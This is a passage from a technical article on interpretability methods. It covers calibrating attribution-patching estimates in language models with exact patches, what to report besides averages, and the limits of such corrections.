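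The 256 patches covered less than 2% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Compared with using the same time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error by 17% on the Mary-and-John task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. However, the original estimates were already quite accurate. In a smaller comparison on the Mary-and-John task, Guided-AP reduced the total error from 1.5% of the total effect to 0.95%. It took 2.7 seconds per layer, compared with 0.3 for ordinary attribution patching and 125 for patching every neuron.

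The correction worked because many errors in a layer had the same sign, and because the 64 neurons were representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the results were worse than with no correction in eight of nine settings, and the error nearly doubled on the Mary-and-John task in Gemma.

The time Guided-AP saves depends on the task. On the Mary-and-John task, patching the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough, and Guided-AP was about three times slower. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

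The other version corrects averages over many prompts and is closer to the two-stage formula. The researchers made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on a set of calibration prompts and computed the average error for each head they measured. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although they measured only 13–18% of the heads. Using the 1,600 exact effects as averages, without the gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error across the six combinations of model and task.

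On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because the researchers patched the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt instead of sampling at random. As a result, they measured some heads only on prompts where those heads seemed unusually important. Suppose a head's estimate is 0.5 too high on a tenth of prompts and correct on the rest. Its average error is 0.05, but a researcher who measures it only on that tenth will subtract 0.5 and leave the average 0.45 too low. A correction reduces the error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the correct size. Random sampling would avoid this bias, but 1,600 patches spread over 784 heads would give only about two measurements per head.

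Calibration also uses computation that could go to exact patches. In the settings where correcting averages helped, the researchers projected that the benefit would make up for the added computation after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same computation for exact patches was better in every setting.

Guided-AP can also use the errors to decide which heads to patch exactly on later prompts. This requires only the typical size of a head's error, while correcting an average also requires the error's sign. Errors that cancel across prompts don't affect the average, but they still make the estimate on any one prompt unreliable. Zhang and Wang's reliability score serves the same purpose but predicts the error's size from curvature, without exact patches.

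### What to report besides the average

A report should give the share of inputs whose effect has the opposite sign to the average, along with a few quantiles of the individual effects, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These figures need error margins. If 31 of 100 inputs have the opposite sign, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points. If none of the 100 do, the true share could be as high as 3%.

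Estimates that take little compute can help here too. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to quantiles by correcting the share of cases below each threshold. Suppose 12% of 10,000 gradient estimates are below −0.5. In the sample with exact runs, 14% of the estimates are below −0.5 but only 9% of the real effects are. The estimates overstate the share by 5 percentage points in that sample, so the corrected share is 12 − 5 = 7%. This figure describes the whole set of inputs but doesn't identify which ones are affected.

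Results for subgroups need separate corrections. Suppose gradient estimates are 0.4 too high on prompts where the answer is Mary and 0.1 too high where it is John, with equally many of each. Subtracting the average error of 0.25 from both leaves the Mary estimate 0.15 too high and the John estimate 0.15 too low. The overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by 0.3. Mozer shows that adding more exact runs does not reduce this bias, while correcting each group with its own errors removes it.

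Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who use the averages to select a circuit vary the strength of the intervention as well as resample the inputs, because a circuit may appear only at one strength. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a comparison with a network whose weights are random. If the same method finds an equally convincing explanation in the random network, a narrow confidence interval is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

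### What calibration cannot repair

A random sample can miss rare inputs that matter. Suppose an intervention raises the score by 0.5 on 99.5% of inputs and lowers it by 40 on the rest. The average effect is about 0.30. A sample of 100 inputs has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare ones, and its average would then be 0.5. With 400 inputs, the chance is still 13%. Searching deliberately for harmful cases can find them, but the researcher then has to weight them by how often they occur.

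The correction also assumes that the exact sample and the target inputs come from the same distribution. Song and colleagues describe this assumption as largely untestable from the data. If it fails, the exact sample is biased even on its own. Reweighting can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs, but not for a type of input that the sample never included. Errors measured on short template sentences may therefore be useless for correcting estimates on long conversations, and finetuning the model can make old measurements obsolete.

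Exact measurements may also answer the wrong question. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot answer this. Suppose component A feeds component B, both normally have the value 0, and B recomputes to match A whenever A changes. Let the score be

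F = b + 3a(b − a).

Patching A to 1 also moves B to 1, and the score rises by 1. Patching B to 1 while A stays at 0 also raises the score by 1. The product term is zero in both experiments, as it would be for any other patch of A or B alone. But if A is already 1, changing B from 0 to 1 raises the score by 4, from −3 to 1. Single patches would not reveal this interaction, no matter how many the researcher ran or how precisely each was measured.

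Testing whether one component's effect holds when another component changes requires setting both at once. Kadu and colleagues tested two connected attention heads this way in the Mary-and-John circuit of GPT-2 small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They consider the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. For this pair, the effect measured one head at a time seems to hold when both heads are set together.
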